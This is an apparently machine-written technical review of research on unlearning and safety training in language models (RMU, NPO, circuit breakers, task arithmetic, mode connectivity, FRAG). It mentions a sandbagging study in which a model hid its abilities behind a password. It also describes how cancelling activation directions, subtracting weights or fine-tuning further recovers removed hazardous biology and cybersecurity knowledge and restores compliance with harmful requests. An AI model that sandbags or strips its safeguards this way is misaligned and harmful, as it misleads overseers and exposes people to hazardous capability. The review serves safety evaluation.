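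Zhong and Raghunathan did not run this control for the three defended models. A model trained on the same hazardous text with an ordinary loss might also have directions that respond unusually to that text. The high detection rates are therefore good evidence of what the training was about, but weak evidence about whether it suppressed or removed anything.

Some of the changes also extend beyond the unlearned topic. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) found detectable shifts in the activations of NPO and RMU models even when the models answered unrelated questions. WeightWatch would miss a shift that affects all text equally, because that shift would be part of the normal range.

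### Cancelling the directions in an RMU model

Zhong and Raghunathan next tested how the RMU model answers without these directions. When an activation left its normal range along a direction, they cancelled its component in that direction and let the model continue. The table shows the resulting accuracy on the hazardous questions and on MMLU. For the last row, they used a narrower normal range and so cancelled more components.

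| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | – |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | – |
| RMU with cancellation | 39.7 | 31.4 | 56.5 | 0.94% |
| RMU with cancellation, narrower range | 56.2 | 34.3 | 57.0 | 8.54% |

Zhong and Raghunathan report this as recovering 76.92% of the original biology performance and 38.61% of the original cybersecurity performance. These figures are actually shares of the accuracy that RMU had removed. For biology, the calculation is

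(56.2 − 31.2) / (63.7 − 31.2) = 25.0 / 32.5 = 76.92%,

and for cybersecurity it is 6.1/15.8, or 38.61%. Dividing the recovered accuracy by the original accuracy would give 88% and 78%, but that would be misleading, because guessing alone gets 25% of the questions right.

With the stricter setting, the same calculation gives only 26% for biology and 20% for cybersecurity. The large difference suggests that a few unusual conversations had widened the normal range enough to hide much of RMU's effect, which would also help explain its low detection rate. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, so cancellation did not make the model better at multiple-choice questions in general.

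Arditi and Chughtai found something similar in 2024 with a supervised method, which used hazardous prompts to locate the relevant directions. They describe RMU as adding a large "junk" vector to the activations on hazardous text, which makes the model incoherent. Cancelling one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity made most of the text coherent again and recovered about 71% of the lost biology accuracy and 45% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy. WeightWatch did slightly better on biology and slightly worse on cybersecurity, without needing examples of either topic.

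Arditi and Chughtai conclude that RMU has a shallow part, the junk, and a deeper part that remains after the junk is removed. They suspect the deeper part comes from neurons that respond to hazardous text. RMU does not change the inputs to these neurons but shifts their output weights towards the junk direction, so the neurons may stop making their old contributions. If so, RMU overwrote some of the original computation. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

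*LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) describes LUNAR, a method that redirects activations towards states in which the model says it can't answer. An informal report from 2026 found that the update LUNAR makes is close to rank one.

### Random directions and real answers

Zhong and Raghunathan did not test random directions on the RMU model. Their two further comparisons, one using the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original weights and the other using the overall size of the activation change, covered only backdoored models. A test with random directions would show whether the particular directions matter or whether removing any part of the activations would have the same effect. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), which analyzes a model adapted for medicine, similarly uses matched random controls to separate the effect of a component of the weight update from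 the effect of the amount of change.

One example in *Watch the Weights* suggests that the particular directions do matter. The model recovered a biology answer when three directions were cancelled, all from MLP matrices in layers 5 and 6, which RMU had trained. Only about one in twenty of the monitored directions came from trained matrices. But this is a single example, chosen to illustrate a success, so it can't replace a control.

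*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an informal replication of Arditi and Chughtai's supervised test, did include random directions. In an RMU version of Llama-3-8B, cancelling the direction associated with the forgotten topic raised accuracy on the biology questions from 28.0% to 53.9%. The original model scored 73.2%, so this recovered 57% of the lost accuracy. Cancelling random directions produced no significant recovery. The result supports Arditi and Chughtai's interpretation, but the replication didn't test the directions that WeightWatch takes from the weights.

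In the replication, only 40% of the answers that changed from wrong to right came with written reasoning that supported them. The rest had contradictory or incoherent reasoning, or text unrelated to the chosen option. Even among answers that were right both before and after cancellation, only 63% had supporting reasoning, so some of the problem came from the RMU model itself. Still, a multiple-choice score can rise by more than the model's usable knowledge does.

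### The Harry Potter and circuit-breaker models

Cancellation worked least well on the Harry Potter model, although its topic was easy to detect. Asked about Aragog, the giant spider in the novels, the model placed it in a story called "Harry Huggins". After cancellation, the model named Harry Potter but gave the wrong author and invented a home planet for the spider. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on false facts had changed the model's beliefs. The model could also have learned the false facts alongside the true ones, in which case cancelling a few directions would not necessarily restore the true answers.

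Zhong and Raghunathan restored most of the circuit-breaker model's compliance with harmful requests by combining cancellation with another change, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the directions.

### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

Cancelling directions in the activations is different from subtracting the update. It leaves the defended weights as they are. For a single matrix, suppose the columns of U are all the output directions of ΔW. Cancelling them multiplies the matrix's output by I − UUᵀ, and since ΔWx lies entirely within those directions,

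(I − UUᵀ)W₁x = (I − UUᵀ)W₀x.

Cancelling the update's directions leaves the original output, W₀x, without whatever the original model had put in those directions. Subtracting the update would give W₀x in full. In practice, Zhong and Raghunathan cancel only some directions and only on some inputs, and they do this in the running activation, which also contains the results of earlier layers.

In the earlier example, cancelling the direction (0, 0, 1) restores the output for the unsafe input from (0, 1, 0.5) to the original (0, 1, 0), and the model answers. This works because the update only added 0.5 along this direction and left the rest of the output unchanged.

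The example's stronger update cancelled the old output and gave (0, 0, 1). The update's output direction is (0, −1, 1)/√2, and cancelling it gives (0, 0.5, 0.5). Under the earlier scoring rule, the answer gets 0.5 and the refusal 1.5, so the model still refuses. The defended output still contained the original number in its third component, so failure to recover something by cancellation is not evidence that training erased it.

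A successful recovery of knowledge is more informative than a failed one. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, found that some tests of unlearning introduce substantial new information into the model, so it is unclear whether they recover old knowledge or teach it again. Cancellation only deletes parts of the activations, so it can't teach the model anything. WeightWatch also uses the same directions for every question, and they can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated ones. The knowledge that returned in the RMU model must therefore still have been encoded in the defended weights.

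However, that knowledge may have been mostly in the 29 layers that RMU left unchanged. The cybersecurity knowledge that did not return could be gone, or it could lie along directions that cancellation also removed. The lost accuracy could also be on questions that never left the normal range.

Using singular directions adds another uncertainty. In *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, a short account of the same work, Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method is coarse and can't handle superposition. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Singular directions are at right angles to each other, so one direction can mix several subjects, and one subject can be spread over several directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, two of the most extreme transcripts for one direction were about Chinese politics, while the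 others sampled ranged from programming help to a nutrition menu.

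## Scaling back or subtracting the change

Subtracting the whole update from a defended model returns the original model, whatever the training did. Even if someone set every weight in a model to zero, subtracting that update would restore everything the original could do. The recovered behaviour comes from the original weights, which are needed to calculate the update, so it isn't evidence that the defended weights still contained it.

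Researchers sometimes cite the success of subtraction as evidence that a capability survived training. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, applied circuit breakers to a model that hid its abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Removing the circuit-breaker matrices restored the earlier model, which they count as a sign that the training had gated the capability rather than destroyed it. They also found that the circuit-breaker model's accuracy was within 0.04 of the ceiling when given the password. This is better evidence because it comes from the defended weights alone.

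Scaling the update back partway has a milder version of the same problem. The weights along the path are

θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

so at α = 0.9 they include a tenth of every original weight. For the zeroed model, θ₁ is 0 and each matrix along the path is (1 − α)W₀. At α = 0.99, a matrix that scores possible answers would give scores a hundredth of the original size but rank the answers exactly as before. Even if behaviour returns as soon as α falls below 1, the training could have erased it completely.

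An experiment is more informative if it restores too little of the original model to explain the knowledge that returns. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test of this kind on unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. The test restores the original parameters of selected components and measures how much of the target knowledge comes back. If knowledge returns after restoring only the attention modules, the unlearned MLPs must have kept whatever they contribute to it. The test can't show whether unlearning erased anything from the attention modules themselves.

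An estimate of the original weights would also help when they aren't available. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) poses this problem for a set of models fine-tuned from the same original with LoRA. A good estimate would show that the set determines the original weights, but not that any one model does, since the others could supply the missing information. Rounding, which Zhang and colleagues used to recover unlearned text, needs only one defended model.

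### Task arithmetic

Weight differences are useful for more than undoing training. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the update from fine-tuning on a task a *task vector*, τ, and build new models with weights

θ + λτ,

where θ is usually the original model and λ is a scaling factor chosen on held-out data. Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. A negative λ moves the original model in the opposite direction to training. Unlike full subtraction, this has no guaranteed outcome, because no training run has produced those weights. If the model gets worse at the task and little else changes, the update must be fairly specific to the task.

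Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments and then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The table shows how many of 1,000 generated texts were toxic and the perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the toxic update | 0.8% | 16.9 |
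| Original plus a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the update matters, not just its length. Results were similar on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Subtracting the updates for eight image tasks, one at a time, lowered the largest CLIP model's average accuracy on those tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random vectors lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but left the average on the eight tasks at 60.9%.

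Ilharco and colleagues judged forgetting only by the models' outputs, so the edited weights may still encode the old abilities.

Updates can also be combined. A CLIP model with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and one with all eight kept 91.2%. Vectors for different tasks were usually close to orthogonal, except when the tasks were related, such as reading handwritten digits and recognising traffic signs. Ilharco and colleagues speculate that being nearly orthogonal keeps the vectors from interfering with each other. Combining vectors worked less well after fine-tuning at high learning rates. The models also had to have the same architecture, and in these experiments they all started from the same pretrained weights.

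The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a larger scaling coefficient λ strengthens the task vector's effect but risks damaging the model's general abilities. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) analyzes a one-layer transformer theoretically and derives how the right coefficients depend on the correlation between tasks. The analysis also supports using sparse or low-rank task vectors.

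### Weight entanglement

Two updates can be orthogonal and still interfere. In the earlier example with three output components, the safety update maps (x, y) to (0, 0, 0.5y). Suppose another update maps (x, y) to (0, −0.5y, 0). The two matrices are never nonzero in the same position, so the cosine between them is 0. But both change the output for the unsafe input (0, 1), and adding the second update halves the old output that the safety update left unchanged.

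Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, state what task arithmetic requires. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ. For two tasks with no inputs in common, the combined model must satisfy

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) for inputs x from task 1,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) for inputs x from task 2,

and return the original output f(x; θ₀) for all other inputs. They call this *weight disentanglement*. Each update may change the model's behaviour on its own inputs in any way, but must leave all other inputs alone.

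They measured violations by counting how often a CLIP model with two updates gave a different prediction from a model with only the relevant update. Such differences were rare near the original weights and became more common once the coefficients exceeded 1, which may be why the best scaling factor is usually below 1. Models with random weights did not have this property, so it must develop during pretraining.

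Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested the idea that task arithmetic works because fine-tuned networks are nearly linear in their weights. They replaced the network with its linear approximation,

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In this approximation, halving the update halves its effect. With all eight task vectors added, the smallest CLIP model averaged 71.4% accuracy, but its linear approximation only 57.1%. Halving the update in a real network therefore needn't halve its effect. For subtraction, however, the approximation worked better, lowering accuracy on the tasks to 14.8% instead of 24.0% at about the same cost on ImageNet.

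Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, apply this reasoning to unlearning by subtraction. The method fine-tunes the original model on the forget set and subtracts α times the resulting update, τ. In the linear approximation, the output for a retained input x changes by

−α τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀).

This is zero only if τ is orthogonal to the gradient for that input. Fine-tuning on the forget set doesn't make τ orthogonal to the gradient for every retained input, and Shi and Wang call the resulting side effects *weight entanglement*. Their argument shows that subtracting τ isn't guaranteed to preserve the model's behavior on retained data, but the size of the damage has to be measured.

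Their measurements, all on image classifiers, are mixed. The aim was to match a model retrained without the forget set. When the forget set was a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, the retrained model classified 89.5% of those images correctly. After subtraction the figure was 97.6%, so the model had forgotten too little. On ImageNet-100 the figures were 88.4% and 89.8%, and subtraction came closer to the retrained model overall than any of the six other existing methods. When the forget set was a whole class, Shi and Wang tuned the scaling factor extensively but report that subtraction forgot either too little or too much. On ImageNet-100 it forgot slightly too little, and the model still classified 2.2% of the class's images correctly.

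Shi and Wang propose a curved path from the original model to one that has already undergone unlearning. The curve bends towards a third set of weights, which they train to keep the loss low on retained data and high on forgotten data. With one unlearning method on CIFAR-10, the best point on the curve reduced the average difference from the retrained model from 2.97 to 1.00 percentage points. The extra training makes the curve a new unlearning method, so we can infer little from its success about the original unlearning update.

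Safety updates differ from these task vectors because safety training usually includes a retain term. That term limits side effects at α = 1, where training ends, but doesn't directly constrain the model at other values of α. Scaling the update could therefore reveal entanglement even if the defended model behaves well. Jain and colleagues saw little entanglement in their small refusal-trained model.

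### From the original model to the unlearned one

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) measured behaviour along many such paths, evaluating 16 evenly spaced models on each. Their language-model tests used TOFU's invented authors, the news articles and novels in MUSE, and the hazardous cybersecurity questions from the RMU work. They applied gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and RMU. Three other tests used classifiers for images, drug interactions described in text, and image-sentence pairs.

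Along straight paths from the original model to the unlearned one, models behaved much like the original for a large part of the way, and their scores on the forget set showed strong forgetting only after a threshold. Cheng and Amiri report no common value for this threshold. They tested 16 evenly spaced points on each path, so they could locate a sudden change only to within about 1/15 of the path.

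A threshold can arise even when everything inside the model changes steadily. In the three-component example, scaling the safety update by α gives the unsafe input a third component of 0.5α. If a later layer triggers refusal once this component reaches 0.3, refusal begins at α = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the first 60% of the update has no visible effect.

An update that erases the old output can have the same threshold. Suppose the update maps (x, y) to (0, −y, 0), which leaves 1 − α in the second component, and the model can answer only while that component is above 0.4, so α must be below 0.6. The table shows the output for the unsafe input under each update.

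| α | Update that adds a signal | Answers? | Update that erases | Answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 0) | yes | (0, 1, 0) | yes |
| 0.3 | (0, 1, 0.15) | yes | (0, 0.7, 0) | yes |
| 0.6 | (0, 1, 0.3) | no | (0, 0.4, 0) | no |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0.5) | no | (0, 0, 0) | no |

The two updates give the same curve of answers, even though at α = 1 one leaves the old output intact and the other removes it. A threshold in the curve therefore doesn't indicate suppression. A gradual curve doesn't rule out thresholds, because a benchmark score is an average over questions. If each question has its own threshold and these are spread along the path, the average falls smoothly.

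Along the path, the model's ability on MUSE to continue the forgotten text word for word fell before its ability to answer questions about it. On TOFU, the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones fell before *forget quality* improved. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, and it is high when the test finds no difference between them. Cheng and Amiri conclude that unlearning first suppresses the wording and only later affects the knowledge.

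This order could also result from how the measures work. Suppose the chance of producing each correct token falls from 99% to 95%. The chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly then falls from about 61% to 8%, while the chance of giving a correct two-token answer falls only from 98% to 90%. MUSE gives credit for partial matches, which makes the difference less extreme, but long passages are still easier to disrupt than short answers. Forget quality's p-value can also stay near zero until the two models are similar, so it may jump late even if the model changes steadily.

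Training also may not have followed the straight path. Ilharco and colleagues found that CLIP's updates settled into their final direction early in fine-tuning, so the straight line is a reasonable approximation for those models. It may be less accurate for unlearning, where the forget and retain losses can push the weights in different directions at different times.

### Between two unlearned models

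Cheng and Amiri also connected pairs of unlearned models that started from the same original. For loss L, a path φ(t) between models θ₁ and θ₂ has to satisfy

L(φ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂) on the retain set,

L(φ(t)) ≥ (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂) on the forget set,

for every t from 0 to 1. A barrier on the retain set is a rise in loss, as usual. On the forget set it is a fall, meaning that forgotten material returns partway along. They tried straight lines, and curves whose middle they had trained to avoid barriers.

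Paths between models that differed only in random seed were mostly smooth, and their highest barrier averaged 3.0. Barriers were larger when the training procedures differed. The highest barrier averaged 8.8 when only one of the two models had seen its examples in a planned order of difficulty, and 8.1 when only one had used an optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the loss.

Smoothness doesn't necessarily indicate good unlearning. The table shows the highest barrier in the forget-set scores for three model sizes and three forget-set sizes.

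| Share forgotten | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

A smooth path between two unlearned models can mean that unlearning was easy or that it hardly worked. Paths were smoother for forget sets known to be easy to unlearn, with a highest barrier of 10.3 compared with 18.5 for difficult ones. Paths also became smoother with larger models and larger forget sets, but Cheng and Amiri note that unlearning became worse. Some of the smooth paths for gradient ascent, GradDiff and RMU ran between poorly unlearned models. Two models that have both forgotten little can easily have a smooth path between them, because there is little forgetting to lose along the way.

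Along the path between the weights of two RMU models trained on the MUSE news articles, the scores for forgotten and retained material hardly changed. But a measure of privacy leakage, or whether an outsider can tell which texts were in the training data, swung between −100 and +100. Models with nearly the same weights and benchmark scores can therefore differ in what they reveal about their training data.

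Cheng and Amiri took three evenly spaced models from a path between two unlearned models and averaged their weights with those of the two endpoints. On a straight path, this average is the midpoint. Accuracy on hazardous questions was 63.7% originally, 24.1% after NPO and 21.5% after averaging. They describe the further drop as better forgetting, but guessing gives 25%, so the NPO and averaged models were both at chance.

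After further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, an NPO model quickly regained its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, while the averaged model was much more resistant to relearning. Such text is unlikely to teach the answers, so the NPO model's weights had probably kept much of the knowledge. Averaging may have removed more of it, or only suppressed it more robustly.

### From a retrained model to an unlearned one

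A path to a retrained model is better evidence of whether material was removed, because the retrained model never learned it. On TOFU, Cheng and Amiri found that only models unlearned with NPO had a smooth straight path to the retrained model on measures of forgetting. Scores on retained material stayed fairly stable for every method except gradient ascent, which has no retain term. Because earlier work had linked straight, barrier-free paths to shared internal mechanisms, Cheng and Amiri conclude that most unlearning methods reach their results differently from retraining.

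Suppression would explain such a barrier. In the three-component example, let the retrained matrix map (x, y) to (x, 0, 0), since it never learned to produce the unwanted output. The suppressed matrix maps (x, y) to (x, y, 0.5y). Neither model answers the unsafe input, but the model halfway between them does. Its output is (0, 0.5, 0.25), where the second component is above the 0.4 needed to answer and the third is below the 0.3 needed to refuse.

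If the update had erased the output instead, the unlearned matrix would equal the retrained one and there would be no barrier. A barrier on the forget set is therefore some evidence of suppression, though a barrier can also appear because the two models' training runs diverged. A smooth path is weaker evidence of removal, because suppression can also produce one. If refusal began at 0.15 instead of 0.3, the suppressed model would refuse at every point on the path where it could otherwise answer, and the barrier would disappear.

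The smooth path from the NPO model to the retrained model therefore doesn't show that NPO removed the targeted knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with rounding the weights of NPO models, on a different benchmark, suggest that NPO suppresses the knowledge instead.

### The missing curves for circuit breakers

No one appears to have published interpolation curves for circuit-breaker language models. Zou and colleagues report results for the original and defended models, but none for models in between. The measurement would be simple because training stores its update as separate LoRA matrices, B and A, so each weight matrix along the path is W₀ + αBA.

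Curves of behaviour alone would have the same ambiguity as those for unlearning, but curves of the activations could help identify the mechanism. Suppose the update leaves the old output in place and adds a vector ten times as long at right angles to it. The cosine between the old and new outputs is then

1 / √(1 + (10α)²),

which has already fallen to 0.71 at α = 0.1 and to 0.20 at α = 0.5. Now suppose that the update cancels the old output and replaces it with one of equal length at right angles. The cosine is

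(1 − α) / √((1 − α)² + α²),

which is still 0.99 at α = 0.1 and 0.71 at α = 0.5. Both updates nearly satisfy the rerouting loss at α = 1, but the cosine would fall early for one and late for the other.

These formulas describe one matrix with a fixed input. In a circuit-breaker model with changes in 21 layers, each layer also receives altered inputs from the layers before it, so the measured curves would match the formulas less closely. An early fall would still suggest that training had added a large vector on top of the old computation, as does the growth in activation norms at layer 20. A late fall would suggest that training had cancelled or rotated the old output.

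## Whether distance from the original predicts resistance to further training

A defended model that has moved far from the original might take longer to bring back with further training. In image classifiers, Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods that moved the weights furthest also resisted relearning best. The pattern is much weaker in language models. Chen and colleagues found that models that had moved almost equally far relearned very different amounts, and they argue that which weights moved matters more than how far they moved.

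### Forgetting unusual images

Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million weights, on the 50,000 labelled images of CIFAR-10. The forget set had 500 images, taken either from the airplane class or from all ten classes.

The test depends on which images go into the forget set. A model retrained without 500 typical airplanes still recognises them almost perfectly, because it learns what airplanes look like from the remaining airplanes. The same is nearly true of 500 airplanes chosen at random. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore used atypical images, which a classifier usually gets wrong unless it has trained on them.

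Some of the unlearning methods compute a loss on the forget images. SCRUB pushes the model's output probabilities for these images away from the original model's, and random relabelling trains on a new random label for each image at every step. Siddiqui and colleagues also adapted circuit breakers to the classifier, applying the cosine and distance losses to activations at layers 4 and 7. Other methods train only on the retain set. Two of these add a penalty on the size of the weights, and two others damage the model before training, one by halving every weight and the other by zeroing a random fifth of them.

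After 100 passes of unlearning, Siddiqui and colleagues trained the models for 10 more passes on the retain set, with 0, 10 or 100 forgotten images added. They then tested the models on forgotten images not used in this further training. Even with no forgotten images added, accuracy returned from about 50% to nearly 100% for methods including SCRUB, random relabelling and circuit breakers. The retrained model's accuracy did not rise to that level, so the correct labels must still have been recoverable from the unlearned weights. In this test, a loss on activations gave no better protection than a loss on outputs.

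Siddiqui and colleagues report that a SCRUB model recovered less of what it had unlearned when trained on test images it had never seen than when trained on the retain set. The retain images therefore have an effect that similar images lack. One possible reason is that the original weights had fitted the retain and forget images together, so restoring the fit to the retain images also restores the fit to the forget images.

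Rounding the weights did not restore accuracy on the forgotten images, which stayed at its unlearned level until the weights were down to about 8 bits, when the whole model collapsed. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the difference from language models mainly to language models having many more weights.

### Distance and barriers to the original

Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance between the original and unlearned weights, leaving out the statistics that the network uses to normalise its activations. SCRUB, random relabelling and circuit breakers moved the model only a little. The two methods that penalise the size of the weights moved it further and resisted relearning better.

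They also tested models along the straight line from the original to each unlearned model. They found no barrier for vulnerable methods such as SCRUB, but found one for the two methods with a weight penalty. A barrier also separated the retrained model from the original, although both had started from the same random weights.

These results are confounded by a difference in training loss. The most vulnerable methods all put a loss on the forget images, while the more resistant methods that use a weight penalty do not. A model can satisfy a loss on the forget images by masking the correct answer, which further training may easily undo. Shrinking all the weights while training on the retain set weakens everything that the retain set doesn't maintain. This moves the model further, but the distance may be a by-product of what makes the model resistant.

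### Moving the weights on purpose

To test whether separating the models helps, Siddiqui and colleagues designed three methods. The first, *weight distortion*, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then repairs the model on the retain set. The noise alone moves 11 million weights a distance of about

0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66.

The second method rewards distance directly, by minimising

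retain loss − c · ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖,

where c is a positive constant. The third tries to create a barrier. It minimises the retain loss of the unlearned model while maximising the loss of the model halfway to the original,

retain loss(θ₁) − 0.001 · loss((θ₀ + θ₁)/2),

where the second loss covers both retain and forget images.

Weight distortion and the distance term moved the models furthest and made them much more resistant than the existing methods did. The distance term also increased resistance when Siddiqui and colleagues applied it after unlearning with SCRUB or circuit breakers. This is better evidence than the comparison between methods, because the starting model is the same and only the second phase differs. TAR, a defence designed to make language models resist further training, added no resistance as the second phase.

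The most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, which Siddiqui and colleagues describe as a fundamental tension.

The distance term did not protect the larger ResNet-34, which has about 21 million weights. Siddiqui and colleagues had reused the smaller network's settings, which they think were unsuitable.

Weight distortion is close to retraining. The noise damages the whole model, and training on the retain set, which holds 99% of the training images, rebuilds most of it. With enough noise, the procedure would be retraining from scratch. Language model developers can rarely rebuild a model this way, because the retain sets in unlearning experiments are a tiny fraction of the original training text, so equally strong noise would destroy abilities that training on the retain set couldn't restore.

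### Why a barrier gave less protection

On CIFAR-10, the barrier method had the highest barrier of any method but was less resistant than the other two. It moved the weights a fairly small distance. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that its loss acts on outputs and influences the weights only indirectly. They conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than a barrier does.

Another reason is that the method raises the loss at only one point, halfway along a straight line. Further training isn't confined to that line, and in a space with 11 million dimensions it can go around that point. However, the barrier method did resist relearning on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

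Like distance, a barrier doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything, because ordinary differences between training runs can also produce one. The CIFAR-10 results therefore support only the narrower claim that a model has probably not lost much if it stays close to the original and connected to it.

### Connectivity to the original and between unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri measured paths between two unlearned models, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues measured paths from an unlearned model back to the original. If a path back to the original has no barrier, the retain loss stays low all along it. Training on the retain set could then return the model to the original without first raising that loss, though the loss may fall too little along the path to move the model that way.

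A smooth path between two unlearned models does not show that either one resists relearning. Suppose their weights are θ₀ + τ and θ₀ + 1.2τ. Forgetting may hold everywhere between them, but if τ is small and easy to reverse, both models will relearn quickly. If the weights are instead θ₀ + τ and θ₀ − τ, the midpoint is the original model, so the forgotten material returns halfway along the path. This barrier arises because the original lies between the two models, and either model may still relearn quickly.

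In language models, even the barrier to the original may be a poor predictor of resistance to further training. Chen and colleagues measured it for 46 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. It was zero for the 42 models made with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or the pruning method they propose, although some of these resisted relearning far better than others. The other four, made with a different pruning method, had a nonzero barrier.

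### The FRAG score

Chen and colleagues propose the *Forget–Retain Alignment Gap* (FRAG), a score that measures where an update falls. Computing it requires the original and unlearned weights and a small sample of text from the forget and retain sets, but no further training.

A weight W_ij connects input channel j, one of the numbers that enter a matrix, to output i. Let f_j be the typical size of channel j on forget text, and r_j its typical size on retain text. The score rates the importance of each weight for each kind of text:

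F_ij = |W_ij| · f_j / (r_j + ε)

R_ij = |W_ij| · r_j / (f_j + ε),

where W_ij is the original weight and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. F_ij is large for a big weight on a channel that is much more active on forget text, and R_ij is large in the opposite case. Let D contain the squared change to each weight. Then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos is the cosine similarity over all the matrices together. The score is high if the update falls mainly on weights that matter more for forget text.

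Two updates can move the weights the same distance and have different FRAG values. Suppose a matrix has one output and two input channels, and both weights are 1. The channels have sizes 1 and 0.1 on retain text, and 0.1 and 1 on forget text, so F is (0.1, 10) and R is (10, 0.1), ignoring ε. Deleting the second weight moves the weights a distance of 1, as does changing each weight by 0.71. The deletion gives D = (0, 1) and a FRAG of about 1.00 − 0.01 = 0.99. The other update gives D = (0.5, 0.5), which makes the two cosines equal and FRAG 0.

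Chen and colleagues repeated their noise test on Qwen2.5-14B with a standard deviation of 0.004, which moved the model about as far as their pruning method did. The noise changed both kinds of weights equally. Its cosines with F and R were both high, at about 0.38, and differed by only 0.004, compared with 0.092 for the pruned model.

### The gradient argument

FRAG is meant to predict relearning based on how training updates a weight matrix. As noted earlier, the gradient for a single token is g xᵀ, so the entry for weight W_ij is g_i · x_j. If the retain text never activates channel j, x_j is always zero, and so is the gradient for every weight on that channel. Training on retain text then can't reverse any changes unlearning made to those weights.

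In the small example, the second channel is a tenth as active as the first on retain text, so for the same g_i the gradient of the second weight is also a tenth as large. If unlearning deleted the second weight, plain gradient descent on retain text would restore it slowly, if at all.

Chen and colleagues call the argument local and first-order. Training also changes earlier layers, which can activate a previously silent channel. If the training data include forget text, that text activates the channels directly and weakens the protection.

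The optimiser weakens it further, because with Adam a weight whose gradients are small but consistent can move about as fast as any other. Only a channel that receives no gradient at all avoids this, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every weight matters somewhat for both kinds of text.

### RMU and NPO at nearly the same distance

Chen and colleagues' main tests used TOFU's invented authors. They measured forgetting by *extraction strength*, which is based on how much of an answer they had to give the model before it completed the rest word for word. If they had to give it the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score was 1 − 15/20 = 0.25.

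The table gives averages over three forget-set sizes on Llama-3.2-1B, before and after one pass of further training on forget and retain data. Utility is a combined score for performance on everything else. Selective pruning, an earlier method, deletes neurons that are more active on forget text. Forget–retain pruning is Chen and colleagues' method.

| Method | Distance | FRAG × 100 | Extraction before | After | Rise | Utility before |
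|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | – | – | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.007 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.315 | 0.199 |
| GradDiff | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.441 | 0.318 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.205 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.637 | 0.561 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.113 | 0.486 |
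| Forget–retain pruning | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.049 | 0.384 |

RMU and NPO moved the model's weights almost equally far, but further training raised extraction strength three times as much after RMU as after NPO. The two pruning methods moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as any other method, and the model relearned least after them. Of the two, selective pruning moved the weights further, but the model relearned more after it.

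FRAG does not explain the difference between RMU and NPO. Among the four methods without pruning, RMU has the highest score and relearned most, while NPO has the lowest and relearned least, which is the opposite of what the score is meant to predict. But the scores differ by only a few hundred-thousandths, and Chen and colleagues warn that FRAG ranks these methods only coarsely. All four make *dense* updates, which change many weights slightly, so they barely align with anything.

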